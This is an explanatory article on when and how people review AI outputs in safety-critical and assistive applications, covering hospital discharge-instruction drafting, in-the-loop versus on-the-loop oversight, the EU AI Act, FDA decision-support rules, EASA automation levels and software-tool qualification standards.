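# Human review of AI outputs in safety-critical and assistive applications

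## What human review of an AI output is

In human review, a person examines a particular AI output and can accept, correct or reject it. For example, a doctor might read a letter drafted by a language model, strike out a wrong dose and sign the rest. An engineer who tests the model before the hospital buys it is evaluating the system, not reviewing a particular output. Some laws and safety standards require review before anyone relies on an output. Many everyday uses of AI have no such rule, and checking is up to the user.

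The demand arises mostly in two kinds of use. In a safety-critical application, such as a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. An assistive application gives a person access to information, communication or movement that a disability would otherwise limit, as captions do for a deaf viewer. The two overlap. For example, if a deaf patient uses live captions to follow what her surgeon says, a mistranscribed drug name could injure her.

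Anyone who writes or follows rules on human review needs to know when a person must check an output before others rely on it, what makes the check work given that people miss things, and what happens when nobody reviews the output before it reaches the user. The last case arises, for example, when a blind person's phone describes a street crossing and nobody else sees the description.

### A discharge instruction and the people who can correct it

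Patients leaving hospital usually take home instructions on which medicines to take, which to stop, and which symptoms mean they should return. AI models already draft similar instructions. At Cleveland Clinic, an AI system listens to the consultation and writes the instructions that patients take home, according to *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives an example of what can go wrong. A physician had told a patient to stop taking atenolol, a blood-pressure drug, because metoprolol was replacing it. One model's version of the instructions didn't mention medicines. Another's mentioned metoprolol and the patient's blood thinners but left out the instruction to stop atenolol. Atenolol and metoprolol both slow the heart, so taking them together could harm the patient. Suppose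 a hospital's model makes this omission and the faulty sheet is still in the computer.

Prior review is review completed before an AI output takes effect, so a doctor can catch an error before it reaches the patient. The trial protocol *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* has a member of the study team quickly check every AI-written summary for obvious errors and unsafe omissions before a patient gets it. Reviewers must also be able to reject the output. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which physicians used the model's drafts in 57% of discharges and did without them in the rest.

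Someone can also intervene while the system runs, without approving each sheet. For example, the computer might send every sheet to the patient's phone an hour after discharge unless a pharmacist watching the queue holds it back. Any sheet she opens before then gets a prior review, and the others go out unread. If she finds the same omission three times in a morning, she can switch the tool off.

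Retrospective review takes place after an output has taken effect, to find and correct patterns of error. An auditor who pulls last week's sheets and finds the missing line may still be able to telephone the patient, but the main benefit goes to later patients, once staff have changed or withdrawn the tool. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that elapsed time does not distinguish retrospective review from review before an output takes effect. A batch of letters held overnight until someone checks it is still reviewed before any letter takes effect. Hospitals can combine both kinds of review. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, tells them to have users approve each output before further action and to audit their documentation as well.

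Human review is one part of human oversight, the arrangements by which people monitor, override or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of an AI system in a specific task, and divides it into at least three layers. In the discharge sheet example, a doctor corrects one patient's instructions (real-time oversight), a developer watches for declining accuracy across thousands of sheets and retrains the model (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer orders changes after patients report problems (compliance oversight).

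Some oversight restricts what a model can write and involves no review of its output. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has developed a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that go to a patient and her family doctor. According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), clinicians edit and finalise the draft, but they themselves write the passages on medication changes, what they told the patient in conversation, and warning signs to watch for. Setting this limit involved no review of any particular letter, but the limit prevents the model from writing the passage where the atenolol error would occur.

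### In the loop and on the loop

People who work on AI policy often use the metaphor of a loop to describe a person's position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields that gave the human different jobs. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to provide training data. With such varied origins, the phrase now covers almost any human role.

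Baum and Laux propose sorting the cases by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution. They call this involvement constitutive, because it forms part of the decision, and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but she can prevent, change or override it. This involvement is corrective, and the person resembles a switch. The easiest test is to ask what happens if she does nothing. The doctor is in the loop because the sheet stays in the computer until she clicks, while the pharmacist is on the loop because the sheet goes out even if the pharmacist does nothing.

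An influential older scale of automation treats the move from "acts if the human approves" to "gives the human limited time to veto" as one more step up in machine authority. Baum and Laux treat it as a change in the kind of role the human has. Whether a human is a gate depends on the process being considered. A physician was a gate for the Stanford tool's finished discharge summary, but not for the drafts, which the tool wrote every night without any physician's help.

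A reviewer on the loop can catch an error that a reviewer in the loop misses, even though being in the loop seems safer because nothing gets out without a human act. Suppose a doctor has thirty sheets to clear and clicks "approve" on each without reading it. She is in the loop, but the patient still goes home with two heart drugs. The pharmacist is only on the loop, but she may well stop the error if she has time, a list of the patient's medicines before and after admission, and the authority to hold a sheet.

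Baum and Laux conclude that someone who merely rubber-stamps AI outputs is not an overseer. In their view, an overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, and they interpret Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, the same way. Common usage is broader and counts mandatory approval as one form of oversight, but their point about rubber-stamping holds under either definition.

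The argument is conceptual, though, and shows only that the on-the-loop arrangement *can* be stronger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control the strongest form, but notes that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high and that on-the-loop control relies on vigilance, which decays. For example, a pharmacist who has seen only good sheets for six months may stop opening them. Baum and Laux accept that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop may make effective oversight harder.

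Often one person has to do both jobs. The discharging doctor approves the sheet, and she may also be the only person who can notice that the tool keeps omitting the same kind of line. Baum and Laux worry that someone who works within the process loses the distance needed to judge it. They propose either a structurally independent overseer at another level of the organisation or a design that shows when the operator disagrees with an outside benchmark.

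The phrase "in the loop" can still serve as reassurance. When an NHS England official demonstrated the London discharge tool in April 2026, EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) quoted him as saying "the clinician is in the loop". That describes the clinician's place in the process, but not how many errors clinicians stop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this use of the metaphor and compare it to greenwashing, because it implies safety while obscuring what the person does and what the results are. Their objection seems fair and is a reason to ask for figures, but it does not show that the clinicians are failing.

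### What review is supposed to achieve

The most obvious aim of human review is to catch errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited model-written discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in. One invention is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that one reviewer can miss an error that others catch.

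Independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 on a five-point scale) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45), but preferred the edited notes for conciseness. The lower ratings are weak evidence that editing made the notes worse, because the raters agreed poorly about correctness and both differences lost significance when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case. Still, a reviewer can remove correct information as well as errors. The edited notes scored higher on all the measures than notes that physicians had written by hand.

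A second aim is to supply information that the model lacks, since it drafts from the record and ward staff know things that the record does not contain. In the Stanford pilot, physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and inventions in 2%. Some of the omissions concerned doubt about the diagnosis, which a treating doctor may have but not write down. The pilot's researchers judged that physicians could identify such gaps on review.

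That depends on the reviewer knowing the patient. Stanford (2026) reports that one physician valued the drafts most for complicated patients whom she met only shortly before discharge, and that one draft drew attention to an anaemia that the family doctor needed to know about. A doctor who learns about the patient from the draft in this way gains the most from it, but she is probably also the least able to notice what it leaves out unless she goes back to the notes.

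Review also makes a named person responsible for the output once she has accepted it. NHS England states that clinicians remain fully responsible for the content of summaries they finalise with the London tool. Doctors' organisations are uneasy about this. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports a concern that clinicians will be held responsible for errors in AI-generated text. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the defence body MPS argues that doctors should not automatically be held liable for tools that others developed or supplied.

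A review can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. The doctor who clicks through thirty unread sheets catches no errors and adds nothing, but her name is on every sheet, so she can be blamed even though her review made patients no safer. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for the danger that people take the blame for a system's failures. Gaube and colleagues describe the worst case as an arrangement that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

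An incident in London suggests that a reviewer can notice errors in an AI output and still let them into the record. The blog rationals, in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, retells how a healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening. After he visited a hospital for tonsillitis, an AI summary in his record had falsely listed diabetes and probable heart disease. By this account, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but became distracted and saved the uncorrected version. An NHS representative reportedly called it a one-off case of human error, which placed responsibility on the reviewer.

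A signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the draft. Members of the NHS advisory group warned that clinicians may scrutinise drafts less as they get used to the tool, a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it). The programme team plans to audit samples and add controls where review times or editing behaviour look unsafe. Measuring behaviour seems wiser than asking doctors about it, because physicians at Stanford believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary when time logs showed a saving of at most three.

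### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is the document that sets out the argument and ties each claim to its evidence so that someone else can challenge it. For the discharge sheet, the main claim might be that patients will not go home with dangerous medication instructions. The statement "a clinician reviews every sheet" describes a procedure but doesn't show how well it works. To support the claim, a hospital would also need to know how often the drafts are wrong and how many of the wrong ones clinicians correct on an ordinary busy ward.

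This kind of evidence is often missing. BMJ Group reports that 70% of 14,848 digital health technologies in use at the organisations surveyed lacked documented safety assurance, and only 17% had full assurance. These figures are for digital tools in general, with no separate figure for AI.

The dispute over the London tool is largely about assurance. In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the chair of the Royal College of GPs asks for an independent evaluation, including tests in high-pressure settings, to show that any such tool is at least as safe as current practice. The British Medical Association had been told that human sign-off would be the final step, but remained concerned. The hospital has since told NHS England's group that its own audits after discharge found no clinical safety issues. Those findings are relevant, but the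 hospital built the tool, and the college had asked for an independent evaluation.

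## Which safety-critical uses require a human check

Few of the main laws on safety-critical AI require a person to check every output. The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. American medical-device law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its advice. European aviation officials want the evidence about a system to be proportionate to its risk and to how much people rely on it. Laws that require a person to decide each outcome, such as California's law on health insurance denials, tend to be narrower.

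### The EU AI Act asks for systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring or law enforcement. Others are part of a product that EU safety law covers, such as a medical device. Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, but some of the work can pass to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

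The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and testing (paragraph 2).

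Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under paragraph 4, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

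A program might look for bleeding in brain scans and move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The provider might build in a switch that restores the original order, and tell the hospital to have someone compare flagged and unflagged scans each week. The radiologist would need to know, for instance, that the program tends to miss small bleeds, and she would need to be able to ignore a flag or turn the program off. But the four paragraphs don't require her to approve each flag before the scan moves up the list.

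Paragraph 5 of Article 14 supports this reading. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. So the EU's lawmakers wrote a check of every output into the article where they wanted one and left it out of the general duty. This fits Baum and Laux's view that the article is about people on the loop.

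Approval of each output could still be necessary. When software plans the radiation beams for a patient's tumour, a stop button is little use if nobody notices that the plan is wrong until after the treatment. Having a physicist approve each plan may be the only measure that matches the risk. If so, the provider would have to specify it under paragraph 3. Paragraph 1 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a hospital could hardly claim this if its staff had a stop button but didn't know when to press it.

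None of these requirements is binding yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in products a year later, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. Medical devices are in the later group, so the provider of the brain-scan program has until August 2028.

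### Products that come under sector rules

By contrast, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to AI in aircraft and vehicles, whose safety laws appear in Section B of the same annex. The Act instead amends those safety laws. Its full title, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names the regulations and directives it changes, including those for civil aviation, cars, tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment and railways.

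Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the civil aviation regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. An aircraft maker will therefore have to comply with whatever version of human oversight ends up in the aviation rules, rather than with Article 14 directly.

The Omnibus put industrial machinery on the same route. According to a memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to machinery directly, but the Commission must now write them into the Machinery Regulation. The new machinery rules should apply by 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists machinery, aviation equipment and medical devices together under the August 2028 date, although makers of machinery and aircraft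 will get their duties from sector rules, while makers of medical devices will get theirs from the Act.

### Aviation: four levels of automation

In aviation, for example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

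At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with a user or any link to a decision, so there is nothing for a user to approve. For example, a program might sort old radar recordings for researchers. At Level 1, the AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. A program might suggest that an air traffic controller turn two aircraft apart, but nothing happens until she gives the instruction. She is in the loop, and in practice she reviews every suggestion she acts on.

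At Level 2, the AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight. In the same example, the program would send the instruction to the aircraft while the controller watched and could override it. At Level 3, people have little or no ability to intervene in real time. When it announced its latest proposals on such systems, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. An example might be a drone that flies a delivery route with nobody on duty.

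The levels describe what the human does and do not require operators to check outputs. An applicant seeking approval for a Level 2 system, such as a manufacturer, an airline or an air traffic service, does not have to turn it into a Level 1 system by adding a person who approves each action. The applicant does have to produce evidence, and EASA wants the amount to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

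EASA also tells authorities that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The controller at Level 2, for example, may cope well with one wrong instruction on a quiet afternoon, but the program is most likely to need correcting in a storm or an emergency, when she has many aircraft to watch. An applicant who tested her only on quiet afternoons would have little evidence of how she would cope in those conditions.

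These are still mostly guidance and proposals. In March 2024, EASA published guidance on Level 1 and Level 2 in Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper. It released proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, is closer to regulation. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Article 14. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting both Issue 03 and the notice as proposals, so neither yet binds airlines or manufacturers.

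### American medical software: four criteria

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about patients, out of that category. The exemption is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, and a developer has to satisfy all four of its criteria:

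1. The software is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
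4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

To stay outside device law, the developer must make it possible for the clinician to check the software's output, but the exemption doesn't require the clinician to do so. Software that misses any one of the criteria can be a device, and the FDA can then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. So in this part of American law, the possibility of human review partly replaces regulation of the product, whereas under the AI Act, human oversight is one of several requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

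Reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes more than reviewing the recommendation. A doctor who reads "consider drug A" and finds it plausible has reviewed the output. To review the basis, she needs to know which patient facts the program used, which studies or guidelines it applied, and how these led to drug A. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exemption, recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data.

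Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device. One program lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them and flags any expected input that is missing, so it meets the criterion. Another program analyzes a patient's record and her latest mammography report and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the clinician has enough time and training to consider its advice. The FDA still counts it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which inputs the program uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables led to the recommendation.

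This criterion sets demanding requirements for the software but does little to test how well clinicians review its recommendations. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, but it does not ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A program could qualify even if busy doctors never open the explanation. The criterion may also be hard to apply to language models. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not address how AI products in general could meet the criteria, or how the FDA will treat newer tools such as medical chatbots for clinicians.

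The discharge sheet is an easier case while a doctor assembles it. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that gathers possible post-operative instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional prepare discharge papers. A drafting tool like the one that left out the instruction to stop atenolol might therefore be exempt from device law, as long as the doctor can see the basis for each line. The tool would probably lose the exemption if the hospital let it send instructions straight to patients, because the advice would no longer go to a professional.

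### Time-critical decisions and the January 2026 guidance

The FDA has long refused to exempt software for urgent decisions, but its reason has changed. In its 2022 guidance, it treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion, which covers recommendations to a professional. Critics objected that the law's wording contains no such limit. According to Covington, the FDA moved its objection to the fourth criterion in a revision of 6 January 2026, arguing that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

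The National Law Review noticed that the revised text still said in at least one place that time-critical software failed the third criterion, and suggested that this might be an oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with what it called a minor correction. It deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the revision, probably the one the National Law Review had noticed.

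In practice, little has changed. Software that looks for signs of stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts a clinician is still a device. The new reason is better because it concerns whether a person can do the checking that the exemption depends on. A doctor with a week to choose a treatment for high cholesterol has time to read the guideline behind a recommendation, but a doctor who has just heard a sepsis alarm often doesn't, even if the developer has made the guideline available.

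The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support this concern, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it weakens the rule less, because someone who has no time to read an explanation cannot review it, even if urgency doesn't make her more trusting.

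A bigger problem, as Covington notes, is that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", so developers have to infer the boundary from examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. Likewise, the FDA is lenient toward a program that directs patients with chronic back pain to a specialist or to conservative care, but not toward one that does so for back pain after an injury. The examples don't show how the FDA would treat a program that gives a warning three days ahead.

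### Why review does not exempt image analysis or patient-facing tools

Software that analyses medical images is a device even if a radiologist checks every finding. To avoid being classed as a device, software must meet all four criteria. The radiologist's check helps only with the fourth, and image-analysis software is excluded by the first.

The FDA gives two examples of programs that receive the same amount of human review but are regulated differently. The first turns a radiologist's own written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, which a professional reviews, revises and finalises. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program. The second analyses the image itself to produce the findings, and the FDA still actively regulates it as a device.

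Companies are already building the second kind. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two programs, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that analyze chest X-rays and draft reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both programs its Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up development and assessment but does not permit their sale.

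Oddly, the first criterion Congress set does not closely match how easy the output is to review. A radiologist can look at the scan and see whether the program missed a fracture, which is a more direct check than most doctors can make on a statistical risk score. The criterion makes more sense for other data it covers, such as raw genetic sequences, which few doctors could read. The FDA explains the criterion mainly by pointing out that it has regulated software that processes such data for many years.

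The boundary can also depend on how often someone takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, and software that uses it can qualify for the exemption. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, and software that analyses them cannot. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt, even if they read every recommendation carefully, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. For example, a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal is a device. The FDA says it also fails the criterion on reviewing the basis for recommendations, because it supports a time-critical decision.

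The FDA still leaves some lower-risk health software alone under other policies, and the law separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. But the January guidance offered nothing new for patient-facing tools. According to Covington, drafts from before 2022 proposed lenient treatment for some of these tools, but the FDA dropped the idea.

The FDA may eventually sort generative AI by different criteria. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not even draft guidance. According to a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper rates each function by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences would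 be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Under that scheme, advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low-risk and advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks as high-risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a forceful instruction would not make it count as information only. Functions for patients may rank as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output. If the FDA adopted this approach, a clinician's supervision would still count in a product's favour, but as a matter of degree.

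### Where a human decision is a condition of refusing care

Device law does not apply to all software that affects treatment. The exemption in the U.S. Code also covers administrative software, including programs that process claims or determine whether a patient is eligible for benefits. An insurer's program could therefore contribute to a decision to refuse a patient an operation without being a medical device, and any duty to involve a person would have to come from outside device law.

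California insurance law requires health insurers to have a human make certain coverage decisions. Senate Bill 1120, as enacted in 2024, bars them from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, and having a doctor available to override the software isn't enough. The professional must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

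The law also specifies that the professional must consider the patient's case. On paper, someone who only reads an AI recommendation to refuse surgery and clicks "agree" has not met this duty. Regulators would still need to look at how insurers' doctors spend their time to know whether the requirement works.

### What triggers a human check

These rules use different legal language, but the same features of a system recur in them. The U.S. Code, for example, allows the US health secretary to bring some exempt software back under device law if its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding this, the secretary must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, how far the software supports a professional's judgement, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice, and who will use the software and where.

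The table adds reversibility, which the legal texts discuss less but which strongly affects whether retrospective review is good enough. If a program books a patient into the wrong clinic, someone can rebook her the next day, but a next-day review is too late to prevent harm when the program has triggered a dose of a clot-dissolving drug in a patient who is bleeding.

| Trigger | How it affects the case for a check | Where it appears in the rules |
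|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worse the possible harm, the stronger the case | U.S. Code: likelihood and severity of harm. European Commission: oversight measures that match the risks |
| Reversibility | If nobody can undo the effect, the check has to come first | Innolitics: the FDA's paper would test agents for human checkpoints before irreversible actions |
| Time available | With little time, a check does less good, and the product needs stronger evidence of its own | FDA: time-critical software fails the criterion on reviewing the basis |
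| Autonomy | If the system acts by default, someone needs the means to notice and stop it | EASA: Levels 0 to 3 |
| User | A professional may be able to check the advice herself, but a patient often can't | FDA: only advice to professionals can be exempt |

A sepsis alert is a good test of the table. The program reads hospital patients' records and alerts a nurse when it detects signs of sepsis. The harm from a missed case is severe and may be irreversible. The program has low autonomy, since it only raises an alarm, and its user is a professional, so the table seems to favour relying on the nurse to check each alert. But she has little time, and she cannot check an alert that the program fails to give.

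Under American law, the alert is a device because time is short and the program gives a specific warning rather than a set of options. Its maker cannot avoid regulation by pointing out that a nurse looks at every alarm. In the EU, if the alert counts as a high-risk medical device, Article 14 will require the provider to design for the nurse's oversight from August 2028. The provider will have to make sure that she can interpret an alarm, knows about automation bias and can disregard the program. Time pressure affects which measures are adequate, but it does not rule her out as a safeguard.

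The two approaches also differ if the hospital replaces the alert with something slower, such as a weekly list of suggested treatments for patients recovering from sepsis. In the United States, that change could exempt the software from device law, provided that it explained its suggestions well and met the other criteria. Article 14 has no such exemption, so if the slower program were still high-risk, its provider would have to design it so that people could oversee it effectively, even though a doctor had a week to check each suggestion.

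## When checking the output replaces qualifying the tool

Engineers who build safety-critical systems depend on software tools that never become part of the product. One program turns their code into machine instructions, another runs their tests, and a language model may now draft the tests or list the hazards. A fault in any of these tools can cause or hide a fault in the aircraft or car. The engineers can check what a tool produces, or they can gather evidence that the tool works, which they call tool qualification. Safety standards allow them to provide less evidence about the tool if someone verifies every output.

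Under EASA's September 2026 position, an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An aviation organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

How EASA's rule applies depends largely on the words "fully" and "independently". If a maintenance company uses a model to summarise inspection reports, an engineer who checks one summary in ten has not fully verified the output. Reading every summary without opening the reports is not independent verification either, because the engineer has nothing to check the summaries against. EASA's rule is stricter than the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for the advice.

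### How the established standards make the exchange

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, a company must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output as the standard prescribes. For example, engineers who use a program to generate flight-control code must qualify the program if they trust it enough to skip the code review, but not if they review and test the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's.

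The amount of evidence then depends on how critical the aircraft software is and what harm the tool could do. A code generator could insert an error into that software, while a testing tool could only fail to detect one. A companion standard, DO-330, sets the objectives for five qualification levels. For the most critical software, the generator would need the highest level and a simple testing tool would need the lowest.

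IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes by what they can affect:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot contribute to the code that runs in the safety system.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one in that code.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in that code, directly or indirectly.

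Checking a tool's output can reduce the evidence developers need for the tool, though it doesn't change the tool's class. Developers have to assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and address the ways those tools could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need either evidence that it works as specified or effective measures to control the faults it might cause.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, makes the exchange most explicit. The developer first decides whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. The tool impact is TI1 if it could not and TI2 otherwise. The developer then judges how likely the development process is to prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything less.

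Together these determine the tool confidence level (TCL). The name is slightly misleading, because a higher level means that more confidence in the tool is needed, not that the tool is more reliable. A TI1 tool is always at TCL1, which requires no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 for error detection levels TD1, TD2 and TD3 respectively.

### A language model that drafts test cases

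Suppose a company is writing software for a car's automatic brakes at ASIL D, the most demanding safety level in ISO 26262. One requirement is to switch to a backup mode if a wheel sensor stops sending data for 50 milliseconds. A language model drafts the tests from the requirements, but in one test the sensor stops sending data for 500 milliseconds. Software that takes 200 milliseconds to switch would pass this test even though it violates the requirement.

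The test never becomes part of the car, but it can hide a defect in the brakes, so the tool impact is TI2. Review doesn't change that. It changes the second judgement, on error detection:

| What happens to the drafts | Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer compares every test with its requirement and looks for requirements without adequate tests | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
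| Engineers check some tests, and a program measures how much of the code the tests exercise | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| Engineers run the tests unread, with no other safeguard | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

With full review, the company can argue that the engineer will very probably notice "500" where the requirement has "50", so it can use the model without qualifying it. Without review, it has to show that the model itself is good enough. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. A company that buys access to a general-purpose model can't redo the model's development, so it would probably have to validate the model on a large set of requirements with known correct tests.

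The classification depends on the company's own argument. ISO 26262 sets no minimum detection rate for "high confidence", and a company could claim TD1 without planting faulty tests among the drafts to see how many its engineers catch. The risk left after review also depends on how often the drafts are wrong.

Qualifying a language model as a tool may not be realistic yet. In the workshop presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded-software company Wind River, points out that AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with qualification processes built around predictable tools. He also asks whether anyone can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives. He concludes that developers need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. That seems reasonable, but it gives companies a strong incentive to describe a quick read as full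 verification, since they may have no other way to use the tool.

Model updates are a further problem, because a validation from January may no longer apply if the supplier updates the model in March. A draft amendment to Europe's railway software standard, previewed in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would have developers record and manage the versions of evolving models and data. It also suggests measures such as keeping local copies, so that developers can reproduce a result if the tool is no longer available. The draft notes that tools in all three classes, T1 to T3, can include AI. It adds guidance but no new technical requirements.

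### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool makes most sense when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, a railway timetable may take weeks to write, but a simple program can check whether it ever puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. If the checking program is sound, it hardly matters whether a person, a language model or a random search produced the timetable.

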